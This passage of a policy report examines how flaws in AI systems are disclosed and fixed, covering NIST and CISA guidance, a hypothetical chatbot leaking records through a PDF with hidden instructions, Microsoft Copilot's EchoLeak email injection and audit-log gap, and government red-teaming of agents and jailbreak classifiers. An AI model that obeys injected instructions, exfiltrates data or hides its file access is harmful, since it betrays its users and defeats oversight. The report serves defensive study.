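- *Dates*: when the advisory first appeared, and perhaps its revisions
- *Impact*: what the flaw allows an attacker to do, likely consequences and common attack scenarios, with a severity rating from a documented system
- *Remediation*: what users should do, and any mitigation they can use in the meantime
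- *Contact details*
- *Credit* for the reporter, if the reporter wants it
- *Terms of use*, covering copyright and redistribution

The guide by CISA and its partners adds the root cause, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and *indicators of compromise*, the traces an attack leaves. It also recommends that suppliers publish advisories in a standard machine-readable format, where people can read them without logging in.

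Schaffer and colleagues warn against giving so much detail that the advisory helps attackers. But the information they list as useful for describing affected products includes code for safely testing whether the flaw is present. With conventional software the two can be compatible, since a test may only need to check a version number. With the chatbot, a document that tests for the leak works by triggering it. Even a plain description can help attackers, because anyone who learns that hidden text in a PDF can make the chatbot open other people's records could write such a PDF in a few minutes. Withholding the researcher's file therefore achieves less than withholding attack code for a complicated software bug, and the agency may have to withhold the method as well until other operators have fixed their systems.

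Neither list includes the date of the original report, so an agency could follow both and still not tell readers how long the repair took. A public account of how the agency handled the flaw has to add that date.

### No fixed number of days

SP 800-216 sets no deadline for any of these steps. It calls for each VDPO to specify expected response and remediation times in its internal policy and to set a target schedule for developing fixes. A reporter may never see these internal targets, although the schedule she agrees on with the Coordination Body could have her article appear at the same time as the patch. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* is more helpful to her because it has agencies state publicly how long they ask researchers to wait.

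Binding Operational Directive 20-01 lets agencies set their own target times, but CISA recommends that they acknowledge a report within three business days, assess it within seven days and resolve it within 90 days, all counted from its arrival. Cases involving several parties may take longer. The directive also requires agencies to promise to be "as transparent as possible" with reporters about their progress. Agencies may not submit reported flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to keep a flaw secret for its own use.

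CISA cites a survey by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency to support flexible targets. More than nine in ten researchers wanted some deadline for a fix, but among those who expected a timeline, only 18% thought vendors should keep to it whatever the circumstances. CISA concludes that staying in touch with the person who reported the flaw matters more than the target.

Every quarter, agencies send CISA figures that include the number of valid reports still open after 90 days and the median time to "remediate/mitigate" one. These figures can help CISA spot a backlog. But the median treats mitigations and remediations alike, so an agency that only switched off uploads, without fixing the flaw, could record a very fast time.

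CISA sets deadlines for fixing some flaws. Directive 26-04, its 2026 order on ranking flaws by risk, allows three to sixty days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. Agencies must start following this timetable by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, is making matching rules compulsory for suppliers from the same date.

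These deadlines may do little for the chatbot. They depend partly on whether the flaw's CVE identifier appears in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and a flaw in one agency's own lookup code may never get an identifier. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". FedRAMP does not require a supplier to remediate a flaw fully if a mitigation means that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet.

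### The benefits chatbot from report to public account

Suppose the researcher reports the leak on 5 March, so her 90-day embargo ends on 3 June. The agency could keep a log like the one below from the first day and publish it at the end.

| Date | What happens | Status | What the public learns | Withheld, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | The researcher sends her report. The VDPO replies the next day and copies the report to the Coordination Body. | Unverified | Nothing | Everything. The attack still works, and applicants cannot block it. |
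| 9 March | The agency matches her screenshots with real records, scores the flaw 8.2 and switches off uploads. The Coordination Body alerts the supplier. | Verified; mitigated | Uploads are unavailable | The reason, until the supplier has warned customers with similar chatbots |
| 12 March | The supplier confirms that it has warned them. The agency issues its first advisory. | Mitigated | Uploads could expose other applicants' data. They are off for now, and applicants can send documents by post. | The method and the supplier's name, because other chatbots may still leak |
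| 27 March | The agency finishes searching its logs and writes to the applicants whose details the researcher saw. | Mitigated | An update to the advisory: no sign of misuse since 8 January, when the surviving logs begin | As on 12 March |
| 14 April | The agency introduces sign-in and restricts access to records. The researcher retests with fictitious applicants. The chatbot obeys her document in 50 of 300 attempts but never returns another person's record. Uploads resume. | Leak remediated; prompt injection open | A second advisory: the agency has fixed the leak | The method and the supplier's name, until other customers have restricted access too |
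| 3 June | The other customers have finished. The embargo ends, and the agency and the researcher publish. | Leak remediated; prompt injection open | All the dates, the score and the answers behind it, the cause, the fix, the retest and the gap in the logs | The PDF, which might work on other assistants, and applicants' personal details |

The agency beats all three of CISA's targets by acknowledging the report in one day, assessing it in four and fixing the leak in 40. But the status column shows that the model was still following hidden instructions when the embargo ended. If the log had used a single entry for the whole report, that entry would have been marked "remediated" from 14 April, and readers would not have known that this flaw remained.

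The agency's hardest decision is to publish a notice on 12 March instead of waiting until April. The notice mentions uploads and other applicants' data, which gives a competent attacker a strong hint, and other agencies' chatbots may stay vulnerable for weeks. But Schaffer and colleagues recommend an advisory when a temporary mitigation prevents exploitation, and applicants whose data may already have leaked can watch for fraud only if they know about the possible leak. Warning the supplier's other customers first makes the early notice much safer, if they act on the warning.

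### Who checks the agency

The agency in the log chose to tell the public about the flaw. By 14 April it had a working fix and its log search had found no sign of misuse, so its system owner could have decided that an advisory was unnecessary. The owner would have been judging its own mistake, with advice from the agency's lawyers and press officers, whom Schaffer and colleagues suggest consulting on some announcements. No outside body would have reviewed the decision.

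The main check is the reporter's freedom to publish, which CISA protects by telling agencies not to limit publication once they have addressed a flaw. This check works only if the reporter is an outsider who wants to publish. If one of the agency's own engineers had found the leak, there would have been no embargo date and probably no article. The guidance provides no separate way to make internally reported flaws public.

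No one outside the agency has to confirm that the fix works. The Coordination Body records whatever status the VDPO sends it. CISA suggests that agencies consider asking the reporter to evaluate the fix, and the guide it wrote with its partners describes sharing fixes with the researcher for validation as a best practice. But a reporter may be anonymous or busy, and is likely to retry only the attack she already knows. The same guide also lists "repeatedly accessing the system" as an activity that a disclosure policy may prohibit. Taken literally, that would rule out the 300 attempts in the log, so an agency with an AI system should explicitly allow repeated tests.

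There is still a good case for leaving these decisions with the owner, who knows the system and its users and can switch off a feature the same day without asking permission. According to Schaffer and colleagues, the National Vulnerability Database received more than 20,000 new vulnerabilities in 2021, and a body that had to confirm every fix would soon have a long queue. Involving that body would also mean that more people knew about each unfixed flaw, and the 2026 guide warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Too many advisories would also make it easier for users to miss the ones that require them to act, which is partly why Schaffer and colleagues want advisories to focus on those.

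These arguments are strongest while a flaw is still open. Once the owner has fixed it, speed and secrecy matter much less, and an outside check of the most serious cases, such as leaks of personal data, would not create much of a backlog. It would also help, on a smaller scale, if agencies reported how many flaws they fixed without telling the public. The figures they send CISA each quarter don't include that number, and adding it would reveal nothing about the flaws themselves.

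## Two flaws in Microsoft Copilot fixed without action by customers

In 2025, outside researchers reported two security flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix each flaw for every customer at once. Microsoft assigned a CVE identifier to the first flaw, EchoLeak, and published an advisory. It decided not to tell customers about the second, although that flaw arguably left them with more to do.

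### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching material that the employee can open, such as email, shared files and chat history. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outside attacker could exploit this by emailing the employee. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, it could follow instructions in it and send company data to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

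Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports the timeline given by Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss. Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles such reports. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" and said Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Aim set no firm deadline and waited for Microsoft to finish.

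The date of the final fix is uncertain. Information Security Buzz puts it in May, when Microsoft was still finding problems. The CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June, the day Aim announced its findings.

Microsoft told Fortune that it had updated its products, that customers did not need to act and that the flaw had not affected any of them. Its advisory, as copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as "fully mitigated" and not exploited. As of 14 June, CISA had also recorded no known exploitation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports no known victims either, but says organisations using Copilot had very likely been at risk because no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft was in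 the best position to look for victims, but its statement to Fortune did not explain how it had checked.

Microsoft's public description of the flaw is one sentence long. Ravia's article explains the attack in detail, including how it got past each of Microsoft's defences. Publishing these details no longer put Copilot users at risk, but Gruss believed that other companies' assistants might have the same weakness, and he hoped publication would make their developers "wake up". The article could also have helped attackers. Aim Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, had a commercial interest in the publicity and announced EchoLeak in the press release that launched Aim Labs.

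NIST defines a mitigation as temporary, which makes "fully mitigated" an awkward phrase. Microsoft may have permanently closed the routes that Aim reported. But Gruss traced the flaw to a design in which the model processes trusted and untrusted text together, and he expected a lasting solution to require a redesign or extra controls around the model. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another command-injection flaw in Copilot in almost the same words as those used for EchoLeak.

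### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

Microsoft scored EchoLeak with CVSS version 3.1, which calculates scores with a formula, whereas version 4.0 uses a lookup table. The base score depends on eight metrics, whose values the CVE record lists in abbreviated form.

The first four concern the attack. It works over the internet (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L), and requires no privileges (PR:N) and no action by anyone else (UI:N). Each answer has a fixed weight, and the formula multiplies them:

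Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

No combination of answers gives a higher figure. The fourth answer is debatable, since the attack succeeds only if the employee asks Copilot something. An analyst who counted that as user interaction would replace the last 0.85 with 0.62, and the final score would drop to 8.2. Microsoft's answer is still reasonable, because employees normally use Copilot by asking it questions.

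The last three answers describe the harm: a high loss of confidentiality (C:H, weight 0.56), a low loss of integrity (I:L, 0.22) and no loss of availability (A:N, 0). The formula combines them so that each additional loss counts for less:

Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

The remaining answer, *scope*, records whether the harm extends beyond the component with the flaw to something under separate security control. Microsoft marked scope as changed (S:C), which selects this version of the impact formula:

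Impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

The second term takes off less than 0.01 here. With a changed scope, the formula also multiplies the total by 1.08, then rounds up to one decimal place:

Base score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.29, which becomes 9.3

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the same flaw 7.5. Its analysts agreed with Microsoft about the attack and the loss of confidentiality, but they marked scope as unchanged and integrity as unaffected. Impact is then 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, there is no multiplier, and the total of 7.48 rounds up to 7.5. The two disagreements allow four possible scores:

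| | No loss of integrity | Low loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Only Microsoft's combination counts as "critical". The CVE record does not include either side's reasons. Microsoft's view of scope seems better, because the stolen data could come from mailboxes and file stores that have their own access controls. The case for a loss of integrity is weaker, because the attack Aim demonstrated was data theft, although the attacker could also influence what Copilot displayed.

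### The gap in the audit log

The second flaw concerned the *audit log*, the record of who opened which file and when. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, describes it in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. On 4 July 2025 Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened it. A user could also cause this deliberately. Copilot opens only files that its user is allowed to see, so the flaw did not expose new material. But an employee about to join a competitor could have read through confidential files without creating the usual log entries.

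Korman reported the flaw the same day. MSRC's tracking page showed on 7 July that staff were trying to reproduce it, but Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July. When Korman asked why, MSRC moved the report to the next stage without answering. On 2 August it promised a full fix for 17 August and said Korman could publish from the 18th. Korman then asked for a CVE identifier, and Microsoft refused. In a call with Korman on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Korman is the source for all these exchanges.

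Korman published on 19 August. Three days later, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported an independent check in which the log correctly listed the files Copilot had used. The check covered only one request, but it was more outside testing than the NIST guidance requires.

The flaw was older than Korman first realised. According to heise online's article *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, a founder of the security start-up Zenity, had described the logging problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Anyone who followed that talk had about a year to exploit the flaw. Korman found it by accident while trying to generate log entries to test a Pistachio product, so other people had probably caused gaps in their logs by accident too.

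| | EchoLeak | Audit-log flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Aim Labs | Zack Korman, after an earlier public talk by Michael Bargury |
| Found and reported | January 2025 | 4 July 2025 |
| Fixed | First attempt in April; complete by 11 June | Behaviour changed by 10 July; full fix due 17 August |
| Published | 11 June 2025, by Aim and Microsoft | 19 August 2025, by Korman |
| Severity | Critical; CVSS 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | "Important"; no CVSS score from Microsoft |
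| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | None |
| What Microsoft told customers | Fixed, no action needed, nobody affected | Nothing, and no plan to do so |
| Known exploitation | None | None reported, but the log may not show it |
| Withheld | By Microsoft, the method, which Aim published | By Microsoft, everything, including when the gaps began |

### When a hosted service gets a CVE

Microsoft's first reason for refusing Korman a CVE was that customers did not have to do anything. Its policy had once been not to issue CVEs in such cases. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the CVE Program's 2019 rules allowed an identifier for a cloud flaw if customers or others in the industry had to act. Microsoft used identifiers when it wanted to tell people what to do.

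Microsoft changed the policy in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), announcing that from June 2024 it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. It cited new CVE Program rules for organisations that assign identifiers, including Microsoft. These organisations should publish a flaw and give it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. Microsoft emphasised that either condition is enough.

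EchoLeak fitted the new policy, and its advisory referred readers to the 2024 post. When Korman pointed to the same post, MSRC gave another reason: it had rated the audit-log flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman accepts that this was consistent with Microsoft's policy but objects to the policy, because the CVE Program's second test does not depend on severity. His reading of the rule is the stronger one, because a company that must keep a record of who opens its files has to assess what a gap in that record means, whatever severity Microsoft gives the flaw. But the rule uses the word "should", so Microsoft could depart from it.

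The severity scale makes the problem worse. Microsoft's scale for online services, as of April 2026, rates any bypass of certain logs as "important". If the same rule applied in 2025 and covered this log, the flaw could not have been rated "critical", however many customers it affected. Severity on this scale depends mostly on how sensitive the exposed data is, and a logging flaw may not expose any data.

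Microsoft does not appear to have changed the policy since. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), published in May, says that the severity scale and the criteria for requiring a fix remain the same, but it does not mention the threshold for CVEs. The company still issues CVEs for Copilot flaws that it fixes itself, such as *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which is marked as requiring no customer action.

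People who report a flaw and disagree with Microsoft's decision have little leverage, because Microsoft assigns the CVE identifiers for its own services. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* describes a 2026 dispute over a cloud service that does not involve AI. Microsoft rejected Justin O'Leary's report and issued no CVE. O'Leary says Microsoft then changed the behaviour he had reported without announcing it.

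### What customers can do after the fix

The case for saying little about such fixes is stronger than Korman allows. Customers have no update to install, and a notice that requires no action can distract them from notices about flaws they do need to fix. In 2022 Microsoft said it preferred to notify the specific customers affected by an incident, partly to keep sensitive details from spreading.

However, Microsoft had already done much to keep CVEs that required no action from taking up customers' time. In 2024 it acknowledged that some customers would not want to review these entries, so it added a column to its security guide that lets them filter them out. Targeted notices would not have narrowed the audience much, since any organisation using Copilot before the fix might have had gaps in its log.

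Customers may also need to act even when they have nothing to install. Security Point Break (2026) makes this point about eight later cloud flaws that Microsoft fixed itself, noting that customers remain responsible for their own settings and for the data that a flaw could reach. The audit log fix corrected new entries but could not be relied on to restore the missing ones. Suppose a hospital investigates in October 2025 how a patient's file leaked in June. The log lists only one nurse as having opened the file, and the hospital disciplines her. If its managers had known about the flaw, they would have looked for other evidence.

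Office 365 IT Pros notes that Microsoft also keeps records of employees' conversations with Copilot, which administrators can retrieve separately. Those records might show that Copilot had summarised a file even if the audit log did not name it. But administrators who did not know the log was unreliable would have had no reason to compare the two, and organisations that delete old conversations may no longer have the records.

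A vendor can tell customers about a flaw without issuing a CVE. In an earlier dispute over silent fixes to Microsoft's cloud, Bob Huber, chief security officer of the security company Tenable, told TechTarget that transparency and disclosure concerned him more than a system for labelling cloud flaws. A message to every organisation with Copilot would have served the hospital at least as well as a CVE entry, since hospital managers do not read vulnerability databases.

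### Applying NIST's conditions

SP 800-216 was written for federal agencies, but its five conditions for considering publication can also apply to Microsoft's decisions. Before 11 June, EchoLeak met four of them. It had no public CVE entry, people outside government used Copilot, the flaw might have exposed sensitive information, and other users of the product were at risk. The remaining condition, that the public is in danger or needs to do something, no longer clearly held once Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

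The audit-log flaw meets the condition about public knowledge only technically, because it had no CVE identifier, although Bargury had described it on stage. It also affected a product used outside government and weakened those users' security. Whether it "exposed" information is doubtful, since it only hid access that users already had. But it meets the condition about needing to act more clearly than EchoLeak does, because customers had to stop treating their old logs as complete. Of the two flaws, Microsoft published only EchoLeak.

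The guidance's exception for fixed flaws with no sign of exploitation could excuse not disclosing either flaw. But the exception is poorly suited to the audit log flaw, because the log is the first place to look for evidence of misuse, and it would not show anyone who had successfully exploited the flaw.

Microsoft could have told customers what they needed to know, which kind of log entry might be missing and between which dates, without describing the method. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) gives that information about a separate flaw in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, which failed to log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft also rated that flaw "important" and had fixed it by 5 October, but two of the four kinds of entry later became unreliable again. Datadog could date the gap by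 watching the logs from outside. Outsiders can trace Korman's flaw back to Bargury's talk in August 2024, but only Microsoft could say when it began.

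## CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent

In the summer of 2025, a team at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which it had seen before release. CAISI is part of NIST and is the US government's main point of contact with the AI industry. OpenAI wrote the public account of the findings, whereas the people outside Microsoft who reported the Copilot flaws published their own. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match CAISI's directives.

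### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user and can work on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, describes how CAISI tested it that July. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

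At first CAISI thought that nobody could exploit either flaw because of the product's other security measures. The team then got past those measures by adding *agent hijacking*, a prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker. The combined attack also bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. The team had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. An analyst who scored the two flaws separately, without the hijacking, might have given both a low priority.

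OpenAI does not give the number of attempts behind the success rate. Five successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate between about 24% and 76%, while fifty in a hundred would narrow the range to 40–60%. The difference hardly matters for users, since an attacker could try the same attack on many people.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, though the two flaws may not have been equally hard to fix. The attack's high success rate made OpenAI's fix easy to check. An attack that works half the time would fail five independent attempts in a row only about 3% of the time.

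Blocking any one step of this attack would have stopped it, and OpenAI does not say which step it blocked. Fixing the two software flaws would count as remediation in NIST's terms. Filtering out CAISI's particular hijacking prompt would be a mitigation, and a different prompt might still have worked.

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), another government body that tests advanced models, examined a different part of OpenAI's defences. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. It looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

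OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The institute's testers could also read the reasoning of the monitors, the models that check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off some protections during testing so that the testers could examine others separately.

The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until after GPT-5's release in August, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or further trained its *classifiers*, the models that label content as harmful or harmless. One set of configuration flaws let malicious content into or out of the product without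 triggering moderation. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure improvements to its monitors.

OpenAI reports that by the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak still seems to have been possible, but it took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have their account banned before finishing. That is plausible, but the tests did not check it because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers. An attacker could also spread the work over many accounts.

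Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI access to its *Constitutional Classifiers*, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, and published its account on the same day as OpenAI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the attacks in more detail than OpenAI's account but gives no counts, success rates or repair times. In one attack, the testers falsely stated that a human had already reviewed the content. The classifiers missed this attack entirely, and Anthropic patched the vulnerability. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments.

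Anthropic went further in response to one universal jailbreak, restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a form that the usual detection methods missed. The testers had also recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published, so it may have disclosed the existence of a flaw before finishing the repair. It left out the prompt, and its description is too general to help an attacker much.

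| | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards | Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Apparently July 2025 | From May 2025 | Over the year to September 2025 |
| Reported | Immediately; no date given | During testing, with roughly weekly meetings | During testing, with daily contact at critical times |
| Number | Two vulnerabilities, combined in one attack | More than a dozen reports | Not stated |
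| Severity | No rating; about 50% success | No rating | No rating |
| Repair | Within one business day | Several kinds of fix; no times given | Some flaws patched, one class addressed by a redesign, work continuing on another |
| Published | 12 September 2025, by OpenAI | 12 September 2025, by OpenAI | 12 September 2025, by Anthropic |
| Withheld | Technical details of the flaws and the hijacking prompt | The jailbreaks | The jailbreaks and the number of flaws |

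### What privileged access buys and costs

An outsider who tries a jailbreak usually learns only whether it worked. Anthropic showed government testers its classifiers' scores, so the testers could see whether a failed attempt had come close and adjust the next one. The testers could also develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence. UK AISI could read a monitor's reasoning to see why it had missed something. This access makes flaws quicker to find and helps the developer's engineers see what to repair.

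An existing relationship between testers and a developer removes much of the delay before a vulnerability is fixed. The developer already knows the testers and takes their reports seriously, and the testers know whom to call. By contrast, Aim's Adir Gruss said Microsoft had needed time just to involve the right teams in fixing EchoLeak.

The same access makes it harder to judge how dangerous the flaws were. OpenAI points out that a malicious user without UK AISI's access and expertise would have had much more trouble finding some of them. Many reports from such a team may therefore indicate less danger to the public than one report from someone with an ordinary account.

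Depending on voluntary access also makes a government institute less independent. It has a reason not to publish when a developer stalls, since the developer could refuse to share its next prototype. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention an embargo date, or whether the institutes could have published over their objections.

The institutes published very little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a three-paragraph notice released on 25 September, refers readers to the companies' posts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, adding only that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CAISI has published its own evaluations of Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek and Z.ai, but it could download those models' weights and did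 not need the developers' cooperation.

CAISI has since become less independent. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described staff reporting to the White House and a centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its access to AI systems had grown in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements, and it has also tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

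### What an outsider can check

Much of the information needed to compare this case with the steps in NIST's SP 800-216 comes only from OpenAI. NIST confirms that CAISI tested OpenAI's systems and found security issues, and outsiders can see when each body published. NIST does not repeat OpenAI's claims about the number of flaws, the success rate or the one-day repair. It would presumably have objected to a false account of its own team's work, so there is no particular reason to doubt these claims, but nobody outside the two organisations can verify them.

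In its post, OpenAI gives no severity rating or CVE identifier, does not name the faulty component, and does not say whether CAISI retested the fix. It also does not say whether anyone else had exploited the flaws or whether it searched its logs to find out. The lack of information about exploitation matters most to users because the vulnerable version had already been released. Someone who noticed strange activity in their accounts in July 2025 cannot tell from the post whether ChatGPT Agent might have caused it.

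OpenAI could have answered most of these questions without helping attackers, because the dates of the report and the fix and the result of a log search don't reveal how the attack worked. Still, under SP 800-216's exception for fixed flaws, an agency might not have had to publish anything, and the post did alert other developers to the danger of software flaws combined with hijacking.

### NIST's drafts for AI

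NIST's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, touches on outside reports. Its voluntary guidelines are mainly for developers of large general-purpose models and cover deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon. Two of its seven objectives are to monitor and respond to misuse, and to disclose how the developer manages the risk.

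Under the draft, independent evaluators can help hold developers accountable and develop standards for audits. Members of the public can report misuse to the police, to incident databases or to companies involved in supplying the AI system. Users can also report "model flaws", which the draft defines as model issues that may lead to misuse risk.

This definition covers the jailbreaks that UK AISI found, which on a strict reading fall outside SP 800-216. But it fits CAISI's two flaws poorly. Those flaws let an attacker take over someone else's session, and SP 800-216 clearly covers them. A developer that wanted to handle both kinds of report would have to combine the two documents.

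AI 800-1 remains a draft. NIST (2025) released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. In early December 2026, the centre's news page on NIST's website still listed that draft and no final version.

NIST's newer work has mostly been on other questions. Its Cyber AI Profile, on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST and CAISI were also developing *control overlays*, sets of security measures tailored to particular kinds of AI system. CAISI has since issued key practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating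 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

In June 2026 the US government set up a new route for vulnerability reports. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found, and help prioritise and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary. In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities.

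The name could mislead someone with a jailbreak to report. CISA helps run Gold Eagle and describes its subject as "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), takes this to mean software flaws that AI has discovered. The order does not mention flaws in AI models or define "software vulnerability". CAISI's two flaws would probably qualify, since they were software vulnerabilities and the team used an AI agent to help find them. The hijacking prompt may not qualify, and UK AISI's jailbreaks almost certainly would not.

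Reports come in through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for coordinated disclosure. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains that Gold Eagle checks the reports and removes duplicates, and that those meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes. CISA has also been replacing VINCE, and CERT/CC, in *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, told reporters to send everything meant for CISA through VINCE-NT after 17 November 2026.

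SC Media noted at Gold Eagle's launch that it cannot order a company to fix anything. Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive in August thought it could help tell people about patches but doubted much of the rest. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expected most finders to go to the vendor first and to use the clearinghouse only for flaws that need national coordination. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

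Even if Gold Eagle accepted flaws in hosted AI models, it could do little to speed up their repair, because there may be no patch to distribute. OpenAI, for example, fixed ChatGPT Agent on its own servers. Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, is closer to CAISI's arrangement. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Testers who found a jailbreak in that time could report it to the developer at once. But the access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so the public might hear of the jailbreak only if the developer chose to publish it.

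## Amazon's report of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak. OpenAI, by contrast, had decided for itself how to respond to the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no accepted way to settle the question. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks.

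Anthropic at first kept models of this kind from the public. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the original Mythos model, released in April, could find unknown vulnerabilities in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it to 12 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. This programme, Project Glasswing, later expanded to include many more organisations.

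On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A jailbreak that defeated all those safeguards would in effect give any customer access to Mythos 5.

### From release to return

| Date (2026) | Event |
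|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 9–11 June | Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak and notify Anthropic, on a date that neither company has given. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. |
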